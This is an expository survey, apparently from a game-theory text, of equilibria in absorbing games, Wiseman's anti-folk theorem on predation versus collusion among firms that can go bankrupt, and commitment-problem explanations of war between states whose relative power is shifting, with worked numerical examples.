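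Vrieze and Thuijsman proved that every two-player absorbing game has approximate undiscounted equilibria. They started from the stationary equilibria of the discounted game, followed them as δ approached 1, and added threats of punishment where the limit alone wasn't enough. This works even for the Paris Match, where the discounted equilibrium payoffs don't converge to an undiscounted one. Solan proved existence for three-player absorbing games in 1999, and Vieille proved it for all two-player stochastic games in 2000. The question remains open for absorbing games with four or more players and for general stochastic games with three or more.

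Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, prove that an equilibrium exists in a further class of absorbing games with any number of players. In these games players get nothing until play ends, and every possible ending pays every player a positive amount. The proof also requires that when the combinations of actions that let play continue are grouped by linking those that differ in one player's action, no group forms a rectangle in the table of actions. Suppose two players can each push or wait. If a single push ends the game, play continues only when both wait, and that one cell counts as a rectangle, so the condition fails. If the game ends only when both push, play continues in the other three cells, which form an L shape, so the condition holds.

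A group that isn't a rectangle always has some position with a joint exit, a way of ending play that requires at least two players to change their actions together. A single player may also be able to end play from there by some other action. When the proof uses a joint exit, each player involved takes the required action rarely and at random, so each will usually have taken it many times before they all happen to do so in the same period. The others can count how often each player has taken the action and punish anyone who departs from the agreed frequency, while punishment is still possible. The theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists, but not that its payoffs are good.

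Solan and Vieille don't know how to extend the proof to absorbing games in which players earn something before play ends, or in which some endings give a player nothing. The Paris Match has both features, so only the older two-player theorem applies to it.

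## Price wars that drive rivals out of the market for good

A single choice can end the Paris Match, but driving a rival into bankruptcy usually takes longer and may not work. A firm that sells below cost to ruin a competitor also loses money, and it may fail first. Firms can instead collude by keeping prices high together and sharing the profit. Whether collusion lasts depends on what each firm expects to gain or lose in a price war that continues until one of them goes bankrupt.

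### Games of survival

Game theorists first studied ruin with gamblers in mind. *On Games of Survival* (Milnor and Shapley, 1956) analyzes two players with limited money who repeat a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, until one of them goes broke. Money matters to them only because it improves their chance of survival. Suppose they match pennies for a dollar a round and have ten dollars between them. Either player can make every round an even bet by tossing a coin, so a player who starts with seven dollars wins everything with probability 0.7.

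If some rounds can leave both players' money unchanged, two cautious players may both survive forever. As Milnor and Shapley point out, saving oneself and ruining the opponent are then different aims. The best strategy can depend on how much a player values joint survival, and they treat that value as given. Rubinstein and Rosenthal (1984) later returned to the subject in *Repeated two-player games with ruin*. In a market, the value of joint survival comes from the profit the firms can share, and they have to agree on how to share it.

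### Wiseman's model

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studies a market in which firms can go bankrupt. (Predation means accepting losses to drive a rival out.) Each firm's financial strength is visible to everyone and changes randomly from period to period, with odds that depend on its current strength and latest profit. A weak firm is closer to bankruptcy, and a run of low profits can make it fail. Bankruptcy is permanent (an absorbing state), and a bankrupt firm earns nothing. If only one firm is left, it earns the monopoly profit forever.

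In the simplest version, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms set prices, all customers buy from the cheapest firm, and production costs nothing. A firm can start a price war by charging zero until either it or all its rivals have failed. No firm earns anything during the war, whatever the others charge.

Wiseman makes three assumptions. The first is that bankruptcy is avoidable, meaning that firms sharing the highest possible profit do not go bankrupt. Otherwise, every firm would eventually fail whatever it did. The second is that bankruptcy is achievable, meaning that a firm can hold its rivals' profits so low that they will eventually fail, without making its own failure certain. If no firm could do this, the usual punishments of a repeated game would support collusion. The third is that a firm whose profits are high enough to avoid bankruptcy will eventually come close to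 every possible level of strength. If strengths could settle at levels where no firm wanted to fight, patient firms could collude there. Wiseman calls this third assumption "uniformly irreducible", but the game as a whole is not irreducible, because a bankrupt firm never returns.

His main result also requires that a firm at its strongest, facing rivals at their weakest, can guarantee itself a high enough chance of winning a price war, whatever they do. That chance multiplied by the monopoly profit must exceed an equal share of the most the firms could earn by colluding.

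When players are very patient, the condition for cooperation in the ordinary case with entrenchment gives the same comparison. Suppose two colluding firms earn 1 per period between them, and a monopolist would also earn 1. Each firm then gets c = 1/2 from colluding equally, w = 1 from winning and v = 0 from losing. Very patient firms can sustain collusion only if the entrenchment probability p is at most (c−v)/(w−v) = 1/2. If the stronger firm wins a price war with probability 0.7, it prefers fighting to an equal share.

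### Why patient firms cannot agree on a division

Wiseman's argument also rules out solving this problem with an unequal division that gives the stronger firm more than half.

If both firms are very patient, they cannot collude indefinitely in equilibrium. Either firm can wait until it is the stronger and then start a price war, which it wins with probability 0.7. Because the firm is very patient, the periods spent waiting and fighting barely affect its payoff, so this plan is worth about 0.7, and it would not accept less in any equilibrium. Collusion would therefore have to give the two firms a total of about 1.4, but the market yields only 1.

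The proof allows for one of the firms failing before both have had their turn. If the chance that both survive that long were 80 per cent, each firm would expect at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the two together would still expect more than 1, which is impossible. The chance can be at most 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent. The same argument applies again each time both survive, so the chance that they survive ten such cycles is at most about 3 per cent. Each cycle takes a limited number of periods, and any fixed number of periods carries almost no weight as δ approaches 1. Nearly all of the discounted future therefore comes after one of the firms has failed.

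The argument is weaker when firms are less patient. Suppose a firm has to wait 20 periods for its turn and the price war lasts another 20. Ignoring what the firm earns in the meantime, the plan is worth about 0.67 at δ = 0.999 but only about 0.47 at δ = 0.99, which is less than an equal share.

The firms also don't have to be evenly matched on average. Suppose one firm always has the advantage, with a chance of winning that varies between 0.6 and 0.8. The other firm's chance then varies between 0.2 and 0.4. By fighting at its best moment, the stronger firm can secure a chance of 0.8 and the weaker firm a chance of 0.4, which again add up to more than 1. The stronger firm wants to fight when its advantage is largest.

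### Why the weaker firm cannot buy peace

If their strengths never changed, the firms could avoid a war by giving the stronger one 0.7 of the profit and the weaker one 0.3, which is what each could expect from fighting.

When strengths change, the firm that is weaker today would have to keep paying after it becomes the stronger one. It could then get 0.7 by starting a war, so it would stop paying. The firm that is strong today foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. This is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a bargain to conflict, but the bargain fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

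Wiseman notes that firms could avoid the price war if they could commit to future prices. The stronger firm would still get a larger share, because the least it will accept depends on its chance of winning the war. Letting the firms watch a shared coin toss makes no difference, because the difficulty is keeping an agreement rather than coordinating on one.

The same reasoning applies when several people can each end a relationship. If each person can at some point secure a good outcome by ending the relationship, and those outcomes add up to more than it can ever yield, someone will end it early. Wiseman's examples include deciding when to call an election and an employer's attempt to break a strike by making expiring offers of higher wages to one worker at a time.

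### What the theorem states

Wiseman's Theorem 1 assumes that the condition holds for every possible number of surviving firms from two up to the original number. Choose any small positive number ε. For every δ close enough to 1, every Nash equilibrium then has two properties, whatever the firms' initial strengths:

- The expected discounted time until at most one firm remains is less than ε.
- Each firm's chance of being the sole survivor is within ε of a number in a certain range. The bottom of the range is the chance of winning a price war that the firm can guarantee itself at the start. The top is 1 minus the sum of the other firms' guaranteed chances.

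The theorem rules out lasting collusion in any Nash equilibrium, even one that, unlike a subgame perfect equilibrium, relies on threats a firm would not want to carry out. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Wiseman (2017) calls the result an anti-folk theorem because every equilibrium ends in a fight until at most one firm is left. In the Bertrand case, if a firm is unlikely to fail in any one period, the firms' initial strengths almost completely determine the payoff each can expect, much as the Paris Match has only one equilibrium payoff.

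The price war can start after the first period. At δ = 0.9999, a hundred periods of collusion make up only 1 per cent of the discounted total. Under Bertrand competition, Wiseman rules out even this early collusion if higher profits make a firm stronger and the chance of failing in any one period is small. Prices and profits must then be close to zero as long as at least two patient firms remain. A firm that undercuts its rivals gains that period's profit and also improves its chance of winning the war.

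In the theorem, δ approaches 1 while the probability that relative strength changes in a given period stays fixed, so the result applies to firms that care about a future in which their relative strength will change many times. It does not apply to firms whose δ is close to 1 only because they revise their prices very often. Pęski and Wiseman's folk theorem covers that case.

### When impatience permits collusion

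If firms are not perfectly patient, making them more patient can help collusion, as in an ordinary repeated game, or harm it, because the losses from a price war then matter less to them. Wiseman's *Supplement to “When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?”* (2017) gives two Bertrand markets as examples, one for each effect.

Firms in these markets are either strong or weak, and only a weak firm that earns nothing can fail. In market A, such a firm has a 9 per cent chance of failing each period, and a strong firm has a 10 per cent chance of becoming weak. In market B, the chances are 10 and 15 per cent. The monopoly profit is 1, and colluding firms share it equally. The best time to deviate is when one firm is strong and all the others are weak.

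| Market | Firms | δ | Value of colluding | Value of deviating | Can they collude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.256 | No |
| A | 4 | 0.82 | 0.250 | 0.247 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.506 | No |
| B | 3 | 0.90 | 0.3333 | 0.3328 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.252 | No |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | 0.333 | 0.395 | No |

Greater patience makes collusion possible among the four firms in market A but impossible among the three firms in market B. At δ = 0.90, three firms in market B can collude, but two or four cannot. Adding a firm reduces each member's share of the profit but also a deviator's chance of outlasting everyone else. The margins in some rows are tiny, so the examples prove only that such patterns are possible, not that they are common.

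Coloma's *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion* also finds that the discount factors at which firms can collude may have an upper limit as well as a lower one. In his model, predation occurs when one firm is patient and the other is not. When both are patient, several equilibria exist, and the firms may end up in a war of attrition.

Moderately patient firms can sometimes collude by dividing the profit unequally. In another of Wiseman's examples, with δ = 0.95, a strong firm facing a weak one expects 0.513 from a price war, more than an equal share. The firms can still collude if the stronger one gets 90 per cent of the profit whenever their strengths differ. This raises the stronger firm's income at once, and the extra income helps it stay strong for longer. Wiseman cites studies of real cartels that divided sales among their members, including vitamin cartels whose market shares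 changed over time.

Firms can also collude for a while and then fight. In another example with δ = 0.95, two firms charge the monopoly price when they are equally strong and zero when they are not. A price war lasts 9.3 periods on average and ends in bankruptcy 56 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the stronger firm weakens and collusion resumes. Starting from two weak firms, the first bankruptcy comes after 106 periods on average. If they had fought from the beginning, it would have come after 8.6 periods on average.

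### Markets in which two firms earn more than one

In the Bertrand examples, a monopolist earns as much as all the colluding firms together. In other markets, several firms can earn more together than one firm could alone, so winning a price war is worth less relative to sharing the market.

Wiseman illustrates this with two firms that choose how much to produce and then sell at whatever price clears the market (Cournot competition). Each firm's cost rises with the square of its output, so splitting production between the two firms costs less than producing everything in one. Let R be the ratio of the highest joint profit to the monopoly profit. In this example, R lies between 1 and 2. The stronger firm prefers a war to an equal share of the joint profit only if its chance of winning is greater than R/2.

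The attacker also has a disadvantage. To keep its rival from earning anything, it has to produce so much that the price falls to zero, and it still has to pay for that production. The rival can avoid losses by producing nothing. In each period of the war, the attacker is therefore θ times as likely as the rival to drop one level of strength, where θ is at least 1.

Let K be the number of strength levels above bankruptcy. In the attacker's best case, it starts at the top level and the rival at the bottom. Wiseman shows that patient firms cannot collude if K is greater than

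θ/[(1 − R/2)e] + 1,

where e is about 2.718. The table gives the smallest whole number of levels that meets this test.

| | R = 1.2 | R = 1.5 | R = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **θ = 1** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **θ = 2** | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| **θ = 10** | 11 | 16 | 38 |

A higher R makes sharing more attractive, and a higher θ makes the attack more dangerous for the attacker. In both cases the attacker needs a larger head start before fighting becomes worthwhile.

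For R = 1.5 and θ = 10, 15 levels are enough to prevent patient firms from colluding. The working paper also gives 15, based on a printed threshold of 14.7, but its formula, which also appears in the supplement, gives 15.7 and therefore 16 levels. The printed figure seems to leave out the formula's final "+ 1". The formula gives only a safe upper limit, so fewer levels can be enough. The attacker loses only if it drops K levels before the rival drops one. If drops are rare, each one is the attacker's with probability 10/11, so its chance of losing is (10/11)^K. Patient firms cannot collude once this chance is below 0.25, and it is 0.263 with 14 levels and 0.239 with 15.

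In Wiseman's other example, based on Hotelling competition, a shop would gain nothing by driving out its rival, even if it were certain to succeed. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. Customers value a shop's product less the further away they live. A shop without a rival earns the most, 1/4, by charging 1/2 and selling to the nearer half of the street. With two shops, each can do the same and earn as much as it would alone. Both can charge 1/2 forever in equilibrium. In the terms of the general condition, w is no higher than c.

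### How new firms can make collusion easier

In Wiseman's model, the possibility of entry can make collusion sustainable among firms that would otherwise fight. Economists usually expect entry to undermine a cartel, because a high price attracts new firms that undercut it. One study he cites concludes that entry most likely caused the collapse of the vitamin C cartel in the 1990s.

A cartel can keep new firms out of a Bertrand market when a monopolist could not. Suppose that new firms occasionally get the chance to enter at a small cost. An entrant as strong as a single incumbent would win a price war against it about half the time, which may well justify the cost of entering. Against five incumbents of the same strength, all fighting together, the entrant would win only about one time in six.

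Entry also reduces what a cartel member can gain by breaking the agreement. In the equilibrium that Wiseman constructs, the other members try to drive a deviator out of the market. If it outlasts them, new firms enter and continue the fight until one of them ruins it. The entrenched payoff w is therefore temporary, and to a very patient firm a temporary monopoly is worth almost nothing compared with a permanent share of the cartel's profit. Patience again helps firms sustain collusion, as it does in an ordinary repeated game.

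The result holds if the cartel has enough members and they are patient enough, and a larger cartel may require more patience. It shows only that a collusive equilibrium exists. The same market can have other equilibria with lower prices, and if entry is expensive enough, one firm may be able to deter newcomers alone. Still, easy entry can leave consumers worse off. Without entry, they get low prices during the war and then face a monopoly, but in the collusive equilibrium with entry they pay the monopoly price from the start. Wiseman sees this as a reason for antitrust authorities to look more closely at incumbents that jointly keep others out.

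Some cartels have behaved this way. Wiseman cites Fiona Scott Morton's study of British shipping cartels around 1900, which jointly cut prices when a new firm entered, especially if the firm had little money. An American cartel of steel rail producers cut prices in 1897 after several new producers had entered, and the newcomers soon retreated.

*Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989) models a market with two firms in which a new firm immediately replaces any that fails. Ruining a rival may not be attractive, because its replacement may be harder to deal with. Price wars can still occur, because a firm close to ruin has little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes it an attractive target.

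### Whether a firm can make itself safe

The outcome of a price war is always uncertain in Wiseman's model. In an earlier model by Kawakami and Yoshida (1997), as he describes it, the first of two firms to undercut the other is certain to win after a war of fixed length, so p = 1 in the general condition. Suppose that the war lasts ten periods, that neither firm earns anything during it, and that a monopolist earns as much as two colluding firms together. Starting the war is then worth δ¹⁰, which exceeds an equal share of 1/2 when δ is above about 0.933, so each firm has a reason to undercut first.

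Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, point out that a firm in Kawakami and Yoshida's model cannot avoid being driven out if its rival undercuts it for long enough. In their own model, a firm may be able to prevent this through its choice of output. Two firms choose outputs, profits do not carry over from one period to the next, and a firm that makes a loss in any period goes bankrupt. Outputs are "bankruptcy-free" if neither firm makes a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without going bankrupt itself.

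Suppose, for example, that the market price is 10 minus total output, and that the two firms' total costs are 0.2 and 1 times the square of their output. If each firm maximises its current profit given what the other produces, the efficient firm makes about 3.5 units and the inefficient one about 1.6. These outputs are not bankruptcy-free, because the efficient firm can push the price below the other's average cost of about 1.63 by raising its own output to slightly more than 6.7. Its average cost is then about 1.35, so it still makes a small profit.

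This attack reduces the efficient firm's profit from about 14.6 to 1.9 for one period and then gives it a monopoly profit of about 20.8 forever. The attack is worthwhile if δ exceeds about 0.67. Patience does harm here because only a sufficiently patient firm will accept the initial loss of profit.

The usual threat behind collusion is a permanent return to these ordinary competitive outputs. It therefore does not work when firms are patient, because the efficient firm would abandon those outputs to ruin its rival. In the published version of *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* (2020), the two firms randomise in such cases if their strategies depend only on which firms are still active. The less efficient firm fails with some probability in each period, so monopoly is almost certain in the long run. The probability of predation rises with δ.

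Yet patient firms can collude in the same market. Their joint profit is highest when the efficient firm produces about 3.6 units and the inefficient firm about 0.7. Producing so little keeps the inefficient firm safe, because its average cost is then only about 0.7. To push the price below that cost, the efficient firm would need to produce more than 8.5 units, at an average cost of over 1.7, and would go bankrupt itself.

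Beviá and colleagues prove a modified folk theorem for two firms whose average costs rise with output. If the firms are sufficiently patient, they can sustain in subgame perfect equilibrium any bankruptcy-free outputs that give each firm more than its minmax payoff. The minmax payoff must be calculated using only bankruptcy-free outputs, because a firm that punished more harshly could go bankrupt. In the example, the minmax payoffs are about 15.3 and 1.0, while the outputs that maximize joint profit give the firms about 17.9 and 3.6.

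The theorem does not help if average costs are constant and one firm's costs are lower. The lower-cost firm can then always set a price between the two costs, so no outputs are bankruptcy-free while both firms are producing.

In later work, Beviá and colleagues show that three firms can sustain outputs that are not bankruptcy-free if the two survivors of any attack would compete fiercely with each other, because ruining a rival then brings low profits instead of a monopoly. For larger groups, they prove a folk theorem for payoffs above the minmax level in the full group and in every smaller group that might remain. They suggest that a merger that reduces three firms to two could therefore change how an industry behaves.

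These results differ from Wiseman's mainly because an attacker can risk less. In the model of Beviá and colleagues, one period's loss destroys a firm, so it can never sell below its own cost to outlast a rival. Wiseman's firms can survive losses for a while, and every price war has some chance of success. His assumption that firms can survive losses seems closer to markets in which they have reserves or can borrow. Beviá and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out saved profits matters for their results.

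### Evidence from historical price wars

Wiseman presents several historical price wars as consistent with his prediction. Between 1824 and 1826, steamboat companies fought over passengers travelling between New Jersey and Manhattan. The Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point charged passengers nothing and gave them dinner. Its competitor, the Exchange Line, had far fewer resources and collapsed.

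Southern Bell Telephone accepted persistent operating losses while fighting its competitors around 1900. A rival in Lynchburg, Virginia, proposed that both companies raise their rates and leave each other's subscribers alone, but Southern Bell refused. In 1903 it bought its competitor in Richmond for a third of the original asking price, after five years of heavy losses. Wiseman counts such a forced sale as a form of exit, provided something prevents financially strong firms from simply merging.

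In the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel of the 1880s, bankruptcy did not remove competitors from the market. Courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business. Ruining a rival would only have lowered its costs and made it more aggressive. Bankruptcy was therefore not achievable in Wiseman's sense, so his theorem does not cover this cartel and the ordinary arguments for collusion still apply.

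These cases illustrate the theorem but do not test it. Wiseman chose them because they fit, and he does not estimate how patient the firms were or how likely each was to win. An older theory, that firms with more money outlast their rivals, explains Vanderbilt's victory equally well. In Wiseman's theory, unlike the older one, a strong firm attacks because it expects its advantage to fade. His accounts of the Union Line and Southern Bell do not establish that either company had this fear. Southern Bell may have turned down the offer in Lynchburg because it expected to win.

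Josh Lerner's study of disk drives from 1980 to 1988, which Wiseman also cites, is more systematic. In the second half of that period, when financing was hard to obtain, manufacturers charged less for drives that competed closely with those of poorly funded, undiversified rivals. This is evidence that firms target weak competitors, but it does not show that they were unable to collude.

In many more industries, several firms coexist for decades. Wiseman suggests that these firms may coexist because they are too impatient to fight to the end or because new firms could enter. He expects the theorem to apply mainly where firms face a real prospect of being forced out soon, as in new industries that need large borrowed investments or in industries with falling demand. Both explanations for coexistence are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because an observer can attribute a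 price war to patience and stable collusion to impatience or possible entry. A proper test would need separate measures of how easily firms can enter, how likely they are to fail, and how often their relative strength changes.

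## War between states whose relative power is shifting

War between states kills people and destroys property, so the winner inherits less than the states fought over, whereas a price war between firms may leave the market as large as it was. States can also bargain more freely than rival firms, since they can openly trade land, money and influence. Yet they still fight wars, some of which last for years.

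### Why a costly war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The argument also holds when the players are unequally strong. If one player would win with probability 0.8, war is worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other. Both prefer to war any split that gives the stronger player more than $60 but less than $100. In each case the range of acceptable splits is $40 wide, the combined cost of the war.

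An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't agree on one of the splits that both preferred to war. Saying that a state expected to gain from fighting, or that there was no world government to stop it, is not enough. Fearon thinks only two explanations are convincing if leaders are rational and act for their whole country.

Private information is one cause of war. States have reasons to bluff and to hide what they know, so they may fail to find a split that both would accept. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians thought little of Japan's army. The Japanese could not correct them by saying their forces were good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

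Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because each side knows what the other can do after a few years of fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 still lasted at least five years. Learning about an opponent can also make war more likely. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more confident that they faced an enemy they were unwilling to satisfy.

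Fearon's other explanation is a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the agreement. The same problem stops Wiseman's weaker firms from buying peace.

Some scholars add that certain prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. Powell replies that the two sides could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

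### Why a rising state may be unable to buy peace

A commitment problem can arise simply because one state is growing stronger. Suppose two states share a resource worth 1 in every period. If they fight today, the rising state wins with probability a. From the next period onwards, it would win with a higher probability, b. A war destroys a share k of the resource in every period, and the winner keeps the rest forever, while the loser gets nothing.

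If the declining state attacks today, its average payoff per period is (1−a)(1−k).

If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole resource, worth 1. From the next period onwards, the rising state can secure an average of b(1−k) by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 1 − b(1−k) for the declining state. With weight 1−δ on today and δ on everything later, waiting is worth at most

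(1−δ) + δ[1 − b(1−k)] = 1 − δb(1−k).

The declining state prefers war when (1−a)(1−k) is greater than this. Dividing both sides by 1−k and rearranging gives

δb − a > k/(1−k).

The left side measures how much the balance of power is about to change, with the future discounted, and the right side depends only on how destructive the war would be.

If a = 0.3, b = 0.7 and k = 0.2, then k/(1−k) is 0.25. At δ = 0.9, the left side, δb − a, is 0.63 − 0.3 = 0.33. This is more than 0.25, so the declining state attacks. At δ = 0.7, it is 0.49 − 0.3 = 0.19, which is less than 0.25, so the states can stay at peace. The threshold is a δ of about 0.79.

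At δ = 0.9, the war gives the declining state 0.56 per period on average and the rising state 0.24. Both would do better if they could agree to give the declining state 0.60 and the rising state 0.40 in every period. But once the rising state became stronger, it could get 0.56 per period by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.40. The declining state knows this, and even if it took everything today, it could expect an average of only about 0.50 from waiting, less than the 0.56 it gets from war.

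The calculation assumes that after the shift the rising state takes only what it could have won by fighting, so the declining state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. This happens if the declining state makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a war. With the same numbers, the declining state would then keep only 0.24 per period after the shift, instead of 0.44.

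| Declining state's average payoff | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking today | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Waiting, if it makes the later offers | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Waiting, if the rising state makes the later demands | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

So peace at δ = 0.7 depends on which state makes the offers. If the rising state makes them, war breaks out at any δ above about 0.58. When δb − a exceeds k/(1−k), war breaks out no matter which state makes the offers.

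Fearon also treats the losses from war differently, as a single loss, C, at the time of the fighting. His condition for war, in the notation used here, is δb − a > C(1−δ)². Suppose that C equals the whole resource for five periods. At δ = 0.99 the right side is only 0.0005, so a rise in the probability of winning from 30 to 31 per cent would be enough to cause a war. Powell objects to this kind of assumption because it makes the loss from fighting almost negligible for very patient states. If war instead destroys a share of the resource in every later period, the loss remains significant however patient the states are.

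### Powell's general condition

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) also finds this problem in models of coups, civil wars and lawmaking. In each, two sides have to divide a stream of benefits and can't commit to future divisions. Either side can use force, or some other inefficient form of power, to secure a share permanently, and the share each could secure changes over time.

Let B be the total value of everything the two sides could divide from today onwards. Let M be the amount that the rising side can secure for itself if it has to do so today, and M′ the amount it can secure from the next period onwards. Let N be the amount that the declining side can secure today. (These are minmax payoffs, added up over all periods instead of averaged.) Bargaining fails if

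δM′ − M > B − (M + N).

The left side is the shift in power from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus from bargaining, what would be left if each state took only what it could secure alone. In the example with δ = 0.9, the values are B = 10, M = 2.4, N = 5.6 and M′ = 5.6. The shift of 2.64 exceeds the surplus of 2, so the states fight. At δ = 0.7, the shift is about 0.51, which is less than the surplus of about 0.67.

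The condition can also be written as N + δM′ > B. The declining side can secure 5.6 today, and the rising side can secure the equivalent of 5.04 by waiting. Together these come to 10.64, but only 10 is available. Wiseman's proof about price wars uses a similar sum of what each firm could win at its own best moment.

Powell proves that if his condition holds at some point along every efficient path of play, then every equilibrium of the two-player game is inefficient. The condition never holds in an ordinary repeated game, because each player can secure the same amount in every period, so power does not shift, and the surplus is never negative. This is consistent with the folk theorem.

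One of Powell's examples is Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups. A rich elite can overthrow a government of the poor at an acceptable cost only when the economy is in crisis. The government would like to buy the elite off with several years of low taxes, but it would raise taxes again as soon as the crisis passed. The elite therefore stages the coup during the crisis.

Powell also uses an example from de Figueiredo, in which two parties take turns in office. A weaker party, which seldom wins elections, expects to be out of power soon, so it may use its time in office to make its policies hard to repeal, even though this also makes them harder to adapt. De Figueiredo found that in American states, fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto (a governor's power to strike out single items of spending) where they were politically weak. Powell considers the direct evidence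 for his mechanism strongest in legislatures, where power can change hands overnight.

### How preventive war differs from betrayal

A declining state may start a preventive war only to keep what it has, unlike the player in the simple betrayal described earlier, who breaks off a good relationship to get something better. As Fearon describes it, such a state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. He gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but if Iraq had controlled most of the region's oil, it would have had great bargaining power over the United States.

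The rising state may have done nothing wrong. Its economy may simply be growing faster, and it would gladly promise restraint if anyone could enforce the promise. In the example, it gets 0.24 per period from the war instead of 0.40 from the split, because it can't commit to not breaking the split later.

Patience also affects a different payoff in this model. In the general condition for cooperation, the payoff from cooperating is fixed at c, and δ affects the value of deviating. Here attacking is worth 0.56 at every δ, and the value of peace falls as δ rises because a more patient state gives more weight to the time after the shift, when it will be weak.

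The rising state's future strength is what leads to war, so that state can sometimes prevent the war by giving some of its strength away. At δ = 0.9, the declining state does not attack if b is at most about 0.61. If the rising state handed over enough territory or weapons to reduce b from 0.70 to 0.61, it would raise its average payoff from 0.24 to about 0.44. Fearon suggests that European diplomats followed this logic when they expected a state that had gained territory to let others make compensating gains. The remedy requires a source of power that can be transferred, and land is easier to transfer than a faster-growing population.

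Preventive motives seem to have been common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise moderation there, but Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to the promise.

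In Fearon's reading, the fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

### First strikes and strategic territory

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) distinguishes preventive wars from preemptive wars, in which a state attacks because it fears an immediate attack. A preemptive war requires an advantage to striking first.

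Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Fearon adds that repeated dealings can't help, however long they might continue, because the victim of a betrayal may be dead. This claim is slightly stronger than the general condition. If ambushes often fail, or if each gunslinger is worth more to the other alive than dead, patient gunslingers may still leave each other alone.

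Suppose the two players with $100 to divide each have a 75 per cent chance of winning if they attack first and a 25 per cent chance if the other does. After paying $20 for the war, the player who attacks first expects $55. Neither will keep to an agreement that gives it less than that, so an agreement both would keep requires $110, more than the $100 available. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first.

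Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has often caused wars on its own. European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first in 1914, but the same countries had already been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable bargains, which makes bluffing and misjudgement more dangerous.

A concession can also shift the balance of power if it gives up a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Baliga and Sjöström call this danger "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and found that they kept coming back.

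Fearon showed in 1996 that states can avoid war even when conceding weakens a state, provided each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger state repeatedly demands a little more, always leaving its rival just willing to accept. The weaker state ends up no better off than if it had fought at the start.

War becomes likely when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, greatly affects who would win. In Fearon's version, even a small jump in power can lead patient states to fight. When Powell assumes that war destroys a share k of all later benefits, war is certain only if the jump is at least k/(1−k). With k = 0.2, a single concession would have to cause a jump of 25 percentage points, which he finds much less plausible.

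A state may start a war even when the balance of power is stable, if keeping the peace is expensive. Suppose it must spend 30 per cent of its income on arms every year to deter a rival. A war that it would win with probability 0.9, and that would destroy 20 per cent of its income, leaves it with an average of 72 per cent of its income per year, instead of 70 per cent. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower expected that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

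### Patient states and slow changes in power

Powell doubts that economic growth changes the balance of power fast enough to cause war in this way. If the rising state's chance of winning climbed from 0.3 to 0.7 over ten years, it would increase by an average of only 4 percentage points a year. With a yearly change that small, the condition for very patient states would hold only if war destroyed less than about 4 per cent of the resource. Powell adds that realistic values for such simple models are extremely hard to find.

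Comparing one year with the next understates the problem, however, because a patient declining state also looks further ahead. If the rise takes T periods, the most that the declining state can hope for is to take everything until the rise is complete. The same steps as before then give the condition

δ^T × b − a > k/(1−k).

With T = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, lasting peace is impossible if δ is above about 0.976, which means discounting the future by less than about 2.4 per cent a year. For a rise that takes thirty years, the limit is about 0.8 per cent a year. Slow growth can therefore lead to war, but only between states that care a great deal about the distant future, and few governments discount so little when planning thirty years ahead. Powell's doubt looks reasonable for ordinary economic growth, but less so for a sudden change in military technology.

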